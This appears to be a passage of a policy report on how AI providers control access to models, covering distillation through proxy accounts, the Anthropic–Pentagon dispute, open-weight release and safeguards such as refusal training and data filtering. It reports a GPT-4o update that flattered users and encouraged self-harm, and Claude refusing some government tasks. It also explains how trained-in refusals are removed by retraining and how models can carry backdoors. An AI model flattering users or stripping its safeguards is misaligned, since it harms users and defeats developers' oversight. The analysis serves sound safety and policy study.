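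Operators also use this control on a smaller scale without a government order. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It didn't need to know who its users were, because it wanted to change the model for all of them. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not take back and which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

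### Customers the operator cannot see

An operator has almost complete control over its model but knows much less about who is using it, because an account only identifies whoever opened it, and someone else may be sending the requests.

Resellers exploit this. Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but commercial proxy services buy access elsewhere and pass on requests from customers it would refuse. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When the company banned an account, another took its place. The network also mixed traffic from different customers, so that no single account gave a clear picture of any of them. (A reseller's customers are exposed too, since they have only its word for which model answers them.)

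Some companies from restricted countries don't need a proxy because they can use subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms were reaching its services this way. The provider then has a real company's name and address but doesn't know who controls it. Anthropic now looks for technical signs of users' true location and for services that relay requests, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

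Privacy terms can also limit what an operator knows. A hospital or a bank may want its provider to keep no record of its requests. The provider can still filter each request as it arrives, but it has no history to search later. Anthropic chose detection over privacy when it imposed the 30-day retention rule on Fable 5, and admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the change had real drawbacks with customers. It promised to use the records only for safety, to log each time staff looked at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. A customer that cannot accept those terms has a lawful reason to use another provider.

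Anthropic also applies the rule on cloud platforms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer its models to their own customers, so they may hold the account and payment records that would identify a user. The proxy networks spread their traffic across these platforms and Anthropic's own API. To see the whole pattern, Anthropic has to exchange information with these partners, some of which are also its rivals. The term "whole-system operator" therefore fits a provider less well when it sells through other companies, even though it still controls the weights.

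### Training on a closed model's answers

The limits described so far concern who can use a model, but a user can also copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can distill a closed model without obtaining its weights, by sending it a large number of carefully chosen questions and training on the replies.

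In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. Anthropic says the pattern became visible only across accounts, when many sent variations of the same prompt aimed at the same narrow ability. It linked the traffic to the companies using network addresses, other technical records and, in some cases, help from industry partners.

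Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A ban can end this kind of collection but cannot recover the answers already collected. A model trained on them runs on its developer's servers, under its developer's rules, and Anthropic considers such models unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can get them. An operator can therefore keep control of its model and still lose some control over the model's abilities. Fable 5's filters are partly a response to this problem. They pass suspected distillation requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the copier trains on that model's answers instead.

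It is uncertain how much such copying narrows the gap between models. Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on abilities extracted from American models, and other American developers have made similar accusations, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restricting the chips they can buy. Counting exchanges shows that somebody collected many answers, but not how much better the resulting models became or how good they would have been anyway.

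### Who may switch a model off

An operator can use the same control that stops criminals to mistreat honest customers, and a government can use it, through the operator, against people it has never charged with a crime. The June order gave critics a concrete example.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the legal theory behind the order at least plausible. He objects that officials acted through a letter that contained no standards, relied on disputed technical facts and came amid a personal and political quarrel. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic over its limits on military use, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. He argues that if the state is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must first decide on what grounds and by what procedure.

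Users of a closed model never receive its weights, which makes the model easier to control but export law harder to apply, because that law most clearly covers the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules on foreigners inside the United States require a "release" of technology, and that the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its controls. The department might answer that distillation turns access into a slow transfer of the technology. The essay replies that a skilled programmer can similarly work back from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the program as a release of that code. A company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

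There are arguments in the government's favour. According to Sacks, it asked for a voluntary fix first, and it had no statute designed for the purpose. A slow, open procedure would also poorly suit a flaw that attackers might exploit that weekend. Officials did not concern themselves only with Anthropic, either. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that, around the time Fable 5 returned, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. This weakens the suspicion of a vendetta but hardly answers Rozenshtein, because the list was secret and nobody could apply to join it.

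Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a power of this general kind two days before the letter arrived. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares advanced models to aircraft and proposes that governments be able to block a release or reverse it. He attaches several limits:

- A qualified third party must test the model, and its assessment must inform the decision.
- The power covers only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
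- The law must protect developers against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The June order concerned one of the four risks. Outsiders could not check whether it met the other two conditions, because the government published no independent assessment and no standard that Anthropic had failed. Amodei is not a neutral judge of how much power a government should have over his company, but his limits would also have bound Anthropic. It would have had to submit Fable 5 to mandatory testing and could not have dismissed a bad result as a misunderstanding.

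He writes that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of very capable AI. He wants AI companies to accept more separation of powers than ordinary firms do, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. An appeal against a ban is a much more modest check, and the operator itself reviews the appeal.

The June order cut off several allies overnight from Mythos, which they had been using to find weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week earlier, a presidential memorandum had insisted that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Washington would not accept such a cutoff for its own forces, but it made a company impose one on its allies. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating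 Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that control over access gives Washington leverage only while American models are much better than the alternatives and allies trust the terms of access. Broad or unpredictable restrictions give allies a reason to build or buy something else.

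## Changing to another provider

In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, rejected two rules in Anthropic's usage policy and began replacing the company's models. Customers rarely explain why they leave a provider, but two courts examined the department's reasons.

### Two rules the Pentagon would not accept

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had access through Anthropic's partner companies to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work.

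Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. It relied on the Pentagon's promise to comply, and might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken that promise. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring program scored them for risk, but the program could not block anything and Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic also could not alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had it running. It therefore had far less control over Claude Gov than over its public service, from which it removed Fable 5 in a single night that June.

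In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. It also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough.

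On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include the words "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without Anthropic's restrictions.

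Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*.

Removing Claude took longer than finding another vendor. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Some civilian agencies moved faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access at once, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. But an agency can block a chatbot without having a replacement. The health department announced it was disabling Claude while telling staff to work out what depended on it and what else they might use.

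The Pentagon had the harder job because contractors had built Claude into their own products. Trade associations told Lin that their members might have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Security checks can add to the delay. Anthropic's own clearance for classified work had taken 18 months, and a replacement without one would face a similar wait. Officials chose the 180-day deadline, so it doesn't measure how long the work took, but it does suggest that even a buyer with vast resources and a willing new supplier expected to need months. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months after he had called it a risk.

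### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to bring two cases. Lin decided one in San Francisco on 27 August. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit decided the other on 25 September by two votes to one.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
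| Kind of risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by anyone, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Harmless, since Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on nearly all its claims | Lost; the Pentagon may exclude Claude |

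Because the laws define risk differently, the two courts could reach opposite results on that point without contradicting each other. The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The courts did disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin cited the officials' own words, including a Pentagon memo that counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it was a risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the order of events. In the extract from his opinion in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he notes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it more work, and that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused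 the contract term. That sequence suggests the refusal was the reason, but Anthropic stated its refusal publicly the same day, so timing alone can't show whether the Pentagon was responding to the refusal or the statement.

For usage policies, the most important part of the Washington ruling is about how a vendor controls a model. Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote off switch, and in San Francisco the government had produced no evidence that it did. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training. It reasoned that a deployed model stays as it is, but the Pentagon will want newer ones because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," and Anthropic decides during training what each new version will refuse.

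The majority worried that a model might refuse in the middle of an operation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. Lin's ruling describes an episode from 2025 in which the public version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then arranged for the agency to use the model in a way that suited its work.

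The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, which gives the Pentagon some protection against an unwelcome upgrade. But testing can miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, and government lawyers told Lin that such models are too large and opaque to evaluate like hardware. A more serious problem for the majority is that every developer shapes its models in training. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If being able to decide what the next version refuses is enough to make a vendor a risk, the Secretary could presumably apply the label to any developer.

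Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the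 full court to rehear it because the circuit has reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Leaving a provider and punishing it

Everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, so neither court had to decide the question. Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March, which *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* reproduces, records this agreement. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. If Hegseth had simply dropped the contract and signed with OpenAI, the case would have shown that a large customer can escape a usage policy by changing provider, with some months' work.

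He went further, and the ban on contractors threatened companies that had no objection to Anthropic's rules. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract moved to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. In the cost model set out earlier, a customer faces a penalty if its provider catches it breaking a rule, but here the government threatened to penalise customers for staying with the provider that had the rule. Their departures are therefore weak evidence of how good the alternatives were.

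The government's conduct also casts some doubt on Hegseth's remark about other vendors. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which is for things the country needs. A Pentagon official was still emailing Amodei about contract language on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, and wrote that they were "very close". By April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. It also suggests they did not regard every rival's model as an equal substitute.

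The Pentagon has a serious case, even for someone who dislikes how it behaved. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, argues that a company may decline military business but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The months needed for removal strengthen this argument, because a customer that needs half a year to leave may have to accept its supplier's terms through a crisis. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon would need to call it in real time for an exception to either prohibition. Anthropic's defenders can answer that the Pentagon had accepted these terms for two years, that a contract is the place to settle them, and that removing the only party involved that objects doesn't make elected officials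 more accountable.

### "Someone else will supply it"

OpenAI's quick agreement invites a familiar argument. If a provider refuses a task and its rival performs it the same day, the refusal seems to have cost the provider a customer and protected nobody. Stated in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Another provider has a model that does the task equally well.
2. The people who want the task done know about that model and can get it.
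3. Changing to it costs them little.
4. The other provider has no such rule, or doesn't enforce it.

From these it is supposed to follow that the restriction achieves nothing.

Users can switch to a weaker model if it is good enough for the task, but for work that needs frontier capabilities they may have to wait some months for a suitable alternative. Even a short delay can help if defenders use it, for instance to fix the software flaws that a new model can find.

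A defence ministry can easily learn about alternatives because vendors compete for its attention. A private person who wants something forbidden has to ask different models until one complies, because rankings show which models are good but no reputable provider advertises that its filters are weak. Each attempt leaves a record with a company that might act on it. Criminals can also buy information about weak filters from one another, and no doubt some do.

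The effort needed to change providers varies even more. Changing takes almost no effort on OpenRouter, while the Pentagon gave itself 180 days. The customers most able to find a substitute may be the slowest to adopt it, because they have built the old model into the most systems.

It is often harder than it looks to establish whether a rival provider lacks the rule. Hegseth's January order implies that OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" language. But in an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei referred to a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on, and dismissed it as "safety theater". If he was right that the layer didn't constrain the model, the Pentagon got what it wanted; otherwise it exchanged one set of limits for another. For some tasks, no respectable alternative exists. The major providers all forbid sexual material involving children, so a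 user refused by one of them can't simply switch to another.

The conclusion can fail even when all four premises hold, because a provider may have reasons for refusing besides preventing the task. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical and biological warfare. A laboratory that develops such weapons offers him a job. If he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work more zealously. Williams did not think it obvious that George should accept, since a person's own actions matter to him in a way that other people's do not. Someone who cares only about outcomes will find this self-indulgent, and may add that George would do some good by working slowly. An AI provider in George's position might likewise supply the customer and keep a few safeguards in place. Anthropic tried to do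 that with its two remaining prohibitions, but the Pentagon insisted on having no prohibitions.

### What changes when some users move

Suppose 1,000 people ask a provider for the same forbidden help and it refuses them all. Suppose 800 then give up, 150 find another provider and 50 set up their own model. The refusals have prevented four-fifths of the attempts. If each attempt would do about the same damage, as with crude harassment, that is a large success. But if most of the danger comes from a few skilled people, they are probably among the 200 who kept trying, and the refusals have prevented much less than four-fifths of the harm.

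The provider also can no longer monitor the 200. A company that keeps a suspicious customer, perhaps on a weaker model, can watch for a pattern and report it. Once the customer leaves, the provider's records stop, and someone running a private copy leaves no records with any provider. A strict rule can therefore move the most determined users to where nobody is watching. This is a reason to choose carefully between refusing and observing, but only if the provider could observe the customer to begin with. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon was doing with Claude, so it lost no ability to detect misuse when the Pentagon left.

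Reports from the major providers confirm that some offenders already use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described a Russian-origin propaganda operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' generators, and Chinese-speaking hackers who asked ChatGPT about automating more of their work with DeepSeek. Google's threat intelligence group, in *AI Threat Tracker* (2025), found malware from the Russian military hackers APT28 that used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through an online host. Another program in the same report used Google's own Gemini. Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report described a bot for romance scammers that advertised Claude as its "high EQ model", which suggests that customers could choose among several models.

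Such cases show that the practice exists but provide almost no evidence of how common it is. Each company sees only its own traffic and learns of other models only when an offender mentions them or an outside investigator passes on a lead. The cases also don't establish why an offender picked a second model, which might be because the first refused or because the second makes better videos. To show that refusals lead people to change providers, an investigator would have to follow the same person from a refusal at one company to a successful request at another, and companies seldom share detailed enough records for that.

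Using several providers can also defeat rules that each enforces properly. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can combine models that are each safe when tested separately to do harm that none would enable alone.

### The same argument for open weights

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can reason in a similar way: if people can already do the harmful thing with something else, publication adds little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this thought into a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They call the added danger marginal risk, and ask an assessor to work through six steps:

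1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the increase.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps help prevent both overstating and understating a model's risk. Showing that a model can explain how to make a poison does not establish a marginal risk if a library book explains it too. But even when such a book exists, it is still necessary to check whether the model makes the job easier for people who would never have managed it from the book. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to existing research, they found most of it too incomplete to determine the marginal risk. They found a real increase in risk from sexual images made without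 the subject's consent, but little evidence that attackers were using open models to find software flaws automatically. The second finding is dated, because by October 2026, as described earlier, an open-weight model had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

OpenAI used a comparison of this kind before releasing its gpt-oss models. Wallace and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) trained a copy of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier much. These results contributed to the decision to release the models.

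The choice of baseline can decide the outcome of a risk comparison. o3 ran behind OpenAI's filters and accounts, and OpenAI could withdraw it, so an open-weight model with the same abilities is not equally safe. Comparing the model with others that people can already download avoids this problem, but that baseline moves with each new release. Suppose each release increases some danger by 5% over the last. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, and no single decision looks reckless, but after ten releases the danger is 63% higher.

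Jonathan Glover described this pattern in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. If each bandit steals one bowl, each leaves one person hungry. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers still lose their whole lunch, but no single bandit has made a difference that any of them could notice. An assessor can guard against this by comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date as well as with last month's models. However, the fixed-date comparison can lead the assessor to blame the latest developer for a danger that would remain if that developer published nothing.

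Closed providers have also written the argument into their own rules. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall chance of severe harm. These conditions prevent OpenAI from relaxing its requirements merely by pointing to a competitor, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, and it may be losing customers when it does so.

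### Restraint when rivals may not follow

A small game shows how much depends on what each provider expects of the other. Two rivals, A and B, consider a task that both think harmful. The contract is worth 100 to a single supplier, or 50 each if they share it. Each company counts a loss of 80 if anyone supplies the task, and a further 30 if it has done so itself. The payoffs, again with invented numbers, are:

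| | B refuses | B supplies |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A 0, B 0 | A −80, B −10 |
| **A supplies** | A −10, B −80 | A −60, B −60 |

If A expects B to supply, A does better by supplying too, because it suffers the 80 either way. If A expects B to refuse, A does better by refusing. The belief that the other company will supply can therefore be self-fulfilling. Two companies that would both have preferred to refuse end up supplying, and each is 60 worse off than if both had refused. Rivals can't always solve this by privately agreeing to refuse, since competition law limits such agreements. A company with strong enough scruples would refuse whatever its rival did, as A would if it counted 60 instead of 30 against doing the task itself.

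If the government now fines any company 20 for refusing, then when B refuses, A loses 20 by refusing and 10 by supplying, so it supplies. Joint refusal is no longer stable, even though both companies would still be better off if they both refused than if they both supplied. This is roughly Henderson's worry about Anthropic's replacement. A government that punishes the first refusal helps ensure that another company will take on the task, and can then cite that company as proof that the refusal was pointless.

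The game assumes that the two companies are right about the harm. Hegseth would say they are wrong, and that competition protects the country from a supplier's bad judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses the case where nobody can be sure. In its model, several well-meaning parties each estimate whether an action would do good, and the action happens if even one of them goes ahead. If each of ten providers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous task harmless, there is a 65% chance that at least one will agree to do it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each party should give weight to what the others have decided, and hesitate if it finds itself alone.

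That advice suits cases where one provider could make nine others' refusals ineffective by wrongly allowing a request, but it is less helpful to a user whom all ten wrongly refuse. A security researcher who needs an exploit to test a hospital's network, or a journalist studying extremist propaganda, benefits when one provider judges differently.

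## Copying and modifying a released model

Even if every provider refuses a user, that user can still download an open-weight model and run it without asking anyone. The only safeguards the user faces are those the developer built into the weights before publishing them.

### What publication makes permanent

OpenAI could reverse its faulty GPT-4o update, but Casper and colleagues note that it cannot take back gpt-oss-120b. A developer that finds a flaw in published weights can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies inherit the old version's flaws if they have built it into their products.

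Users can also leave out the filters. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Moonshot's K3 model on Moonshot's service with the company's filter running, and from the published weights on another company's machines with no filter. Both are Kimi K3, but a safety result for one may not hold for the other.

Nobody sees every use of a published model. Each company that hosts it sees only its own customers' requests, and the developer sees little more than download counts.

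A firm may run a copy of a model that several groups have modified in turn. One group might retrain the model to handle Portuguese, another might compress the result to fit on a laptop, and a third might merge it with a different model before the firm downloads it. Any of them could introduce a fault or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If the groups work in different countries, it is hard to establish who is responsible.

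### Which safeguards travel with a copy

| Safeguard | Does it travel with the weights? | What someone needs to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and replies | No | Nothing; the user doesn't run them |
| Account checks, monitoring and bans | No | Nothing; a private copy has no account |
| Trained-in refusals | Yes | A little further training |
| Training meant to resist modification | Yes | More further training, and some trial and error |
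| Absence of dangerous knowledge | Yes | Material from which to teach it, or a way to supply it with each request |

Refusals are the weakest safeguard that stays with a model when it is copied. Removing them takes few resources and can leave the model's other abilities intact. Wallace and colleagues removed them from gpt-oss as part of OpenAI's own testing, and the modified model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation by Jain and colleagues that retraining usually leaves a model's abilities intact and covers them with a thin "wrapper", which more retraining can remove.

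People can also remove refusals by accident. If the firm retrained a model on its past invoices to improve accuracy, it might weaken the model's refusals. *Beyond the Binary* warns that standard tests often miss this kind of damage.

### Training a model to resist modification

Developers have looked for safeguards that are harder to remove by retraining. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that text on a dangerous subject disrupts its internal signals and stops it from using its knowledge of that subject. Other methods simulate an attacker's retraining during the developer's own training and adjust the weights to withstand it.

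Casper and colleagues find that these defences do much worse in other researchers' tests than in their inventors' reports. Inventors often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When outside teams attack, even the best defences last only several hundred steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of examples. One reason is that retraining has many settings, and a defence that withstands one combination may fail against another. The defences that last longer tend to make the model less fluent and less knowledgeable in general.

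Enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so resistance to retraining can only make removing the safeguard more expensive. This raises *c*, the cost of switching to an alternative in the cost model set out earlier. But only one person has to do the retraining if everyone else can download the result. The safeguard therefore has to deter the most capable person who is willing to share, which is much harder than deterring the average user.

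### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A model cannot provide information it never learned, and O'Brien and colleagues tested whether this gap in its knowledge remains after retraining. They used biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so that they could publish the results.

They selected the documents to remove in two stages. First, they searched the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then checked the rest to separate the worrying documents from ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

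O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in what the researchers had removed from the training data. For the strictest version, they removed everything the keyword search had caught, without using the classifier. This was about 8% of the main training data and 9% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end. For a milder version, they kept documents in that final set that the classifier labelled harmless, and so removed only 5% of it.

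It was hard to measure what the models didn't know. The standard test has four answers to each question, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

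To simulate an attack, the researchers then retrained the models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by circuit breaking. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text, as an honest user might do, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

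An attack of 10,000 steps is still small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They have more hope that attackers will struggle to find good training material. The dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the filtering study, are less sure that this difficulty would delay anyone for long.

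An attacker can also give the model the missing knowledge without retraining it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract before each question, the filtered models answered well. An agent with a web browser could find such text itself. Circuit breaking stopped this attack, but no defence or combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together. Filtering should help most with knowledge that is hard to look up, since a person could read easily found information without the model's help. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model that lacks knowledge of a field may also search it less well, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

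O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods about the subject, hoping these would be harder to correct than missing knowledge would be to fill in. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the model's score on the real questions. They suspect that learning even false biology made the model better at guessing.

### Why results differ by subject

Filtering training data has worked much less well against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. Maini et al. and Li et al. removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. O'Brien et al. suggest that this is because a model needs only ordinary language, not precise facts, to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. A fact about a virus, by contrast, may appear in only a few documents, which a developer can remove.

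By this reasoning, filtering could not have prevented the fictitious invoice in the earlier example. A forged invoice looks just like a real one, and a model that had never seen invoices would be no use to the firm. Most rules in a usage policy concern acts like fraud, harassment and deception, which draw on knowledge that everyone wants a model to have. Filtering suits a few technical dangers, and even there it can be hard to decide what to filter out. Casper and colleagues treat hacking as an open question because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

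When training gpt-oss, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. To check the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing, then tested them on biology. gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, so the cut had made no substantial difference.

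This result is compatible with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove a subject completely. Halving the data still leaves a model plenty to learn from, especially a large model, which needs fewer examples of each fact. But O'Brien and colleagues used small models that were not competitive even for their size, and it is unclear whether much stricter filtering would be needed to keep larger ones from learning the subject. Developers could help settle this by publishing how much data they remove and how, which their model cards often leave out.

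### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that publishing the weights would not extend what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, which asks models to exploit real software flaws:

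| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cut | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Moonshot trained versions with and without the material, so comparing them isolates the effect of the cut unusually well. The released model, trained without the material, fails about twice as often as the other version. But the cut removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the rest evidently came from training that Moonshot kept. K3.1 Pro also scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A model that understands code that well will be able to find many of the flaws in it.

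On these figures, Moonshot achieved its aim. The uncut model would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's, and the released one is slightly worse. Anyone who wants an open-weight model for attacking software can still use DeepSeek's.

The scores do not show how much retraining it would take to recover the missing ability. The filtering study is a poor guide because its models had no training on the subject at any stage. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The new model therefore probably retains what K3 learned about attacks in its initial training.

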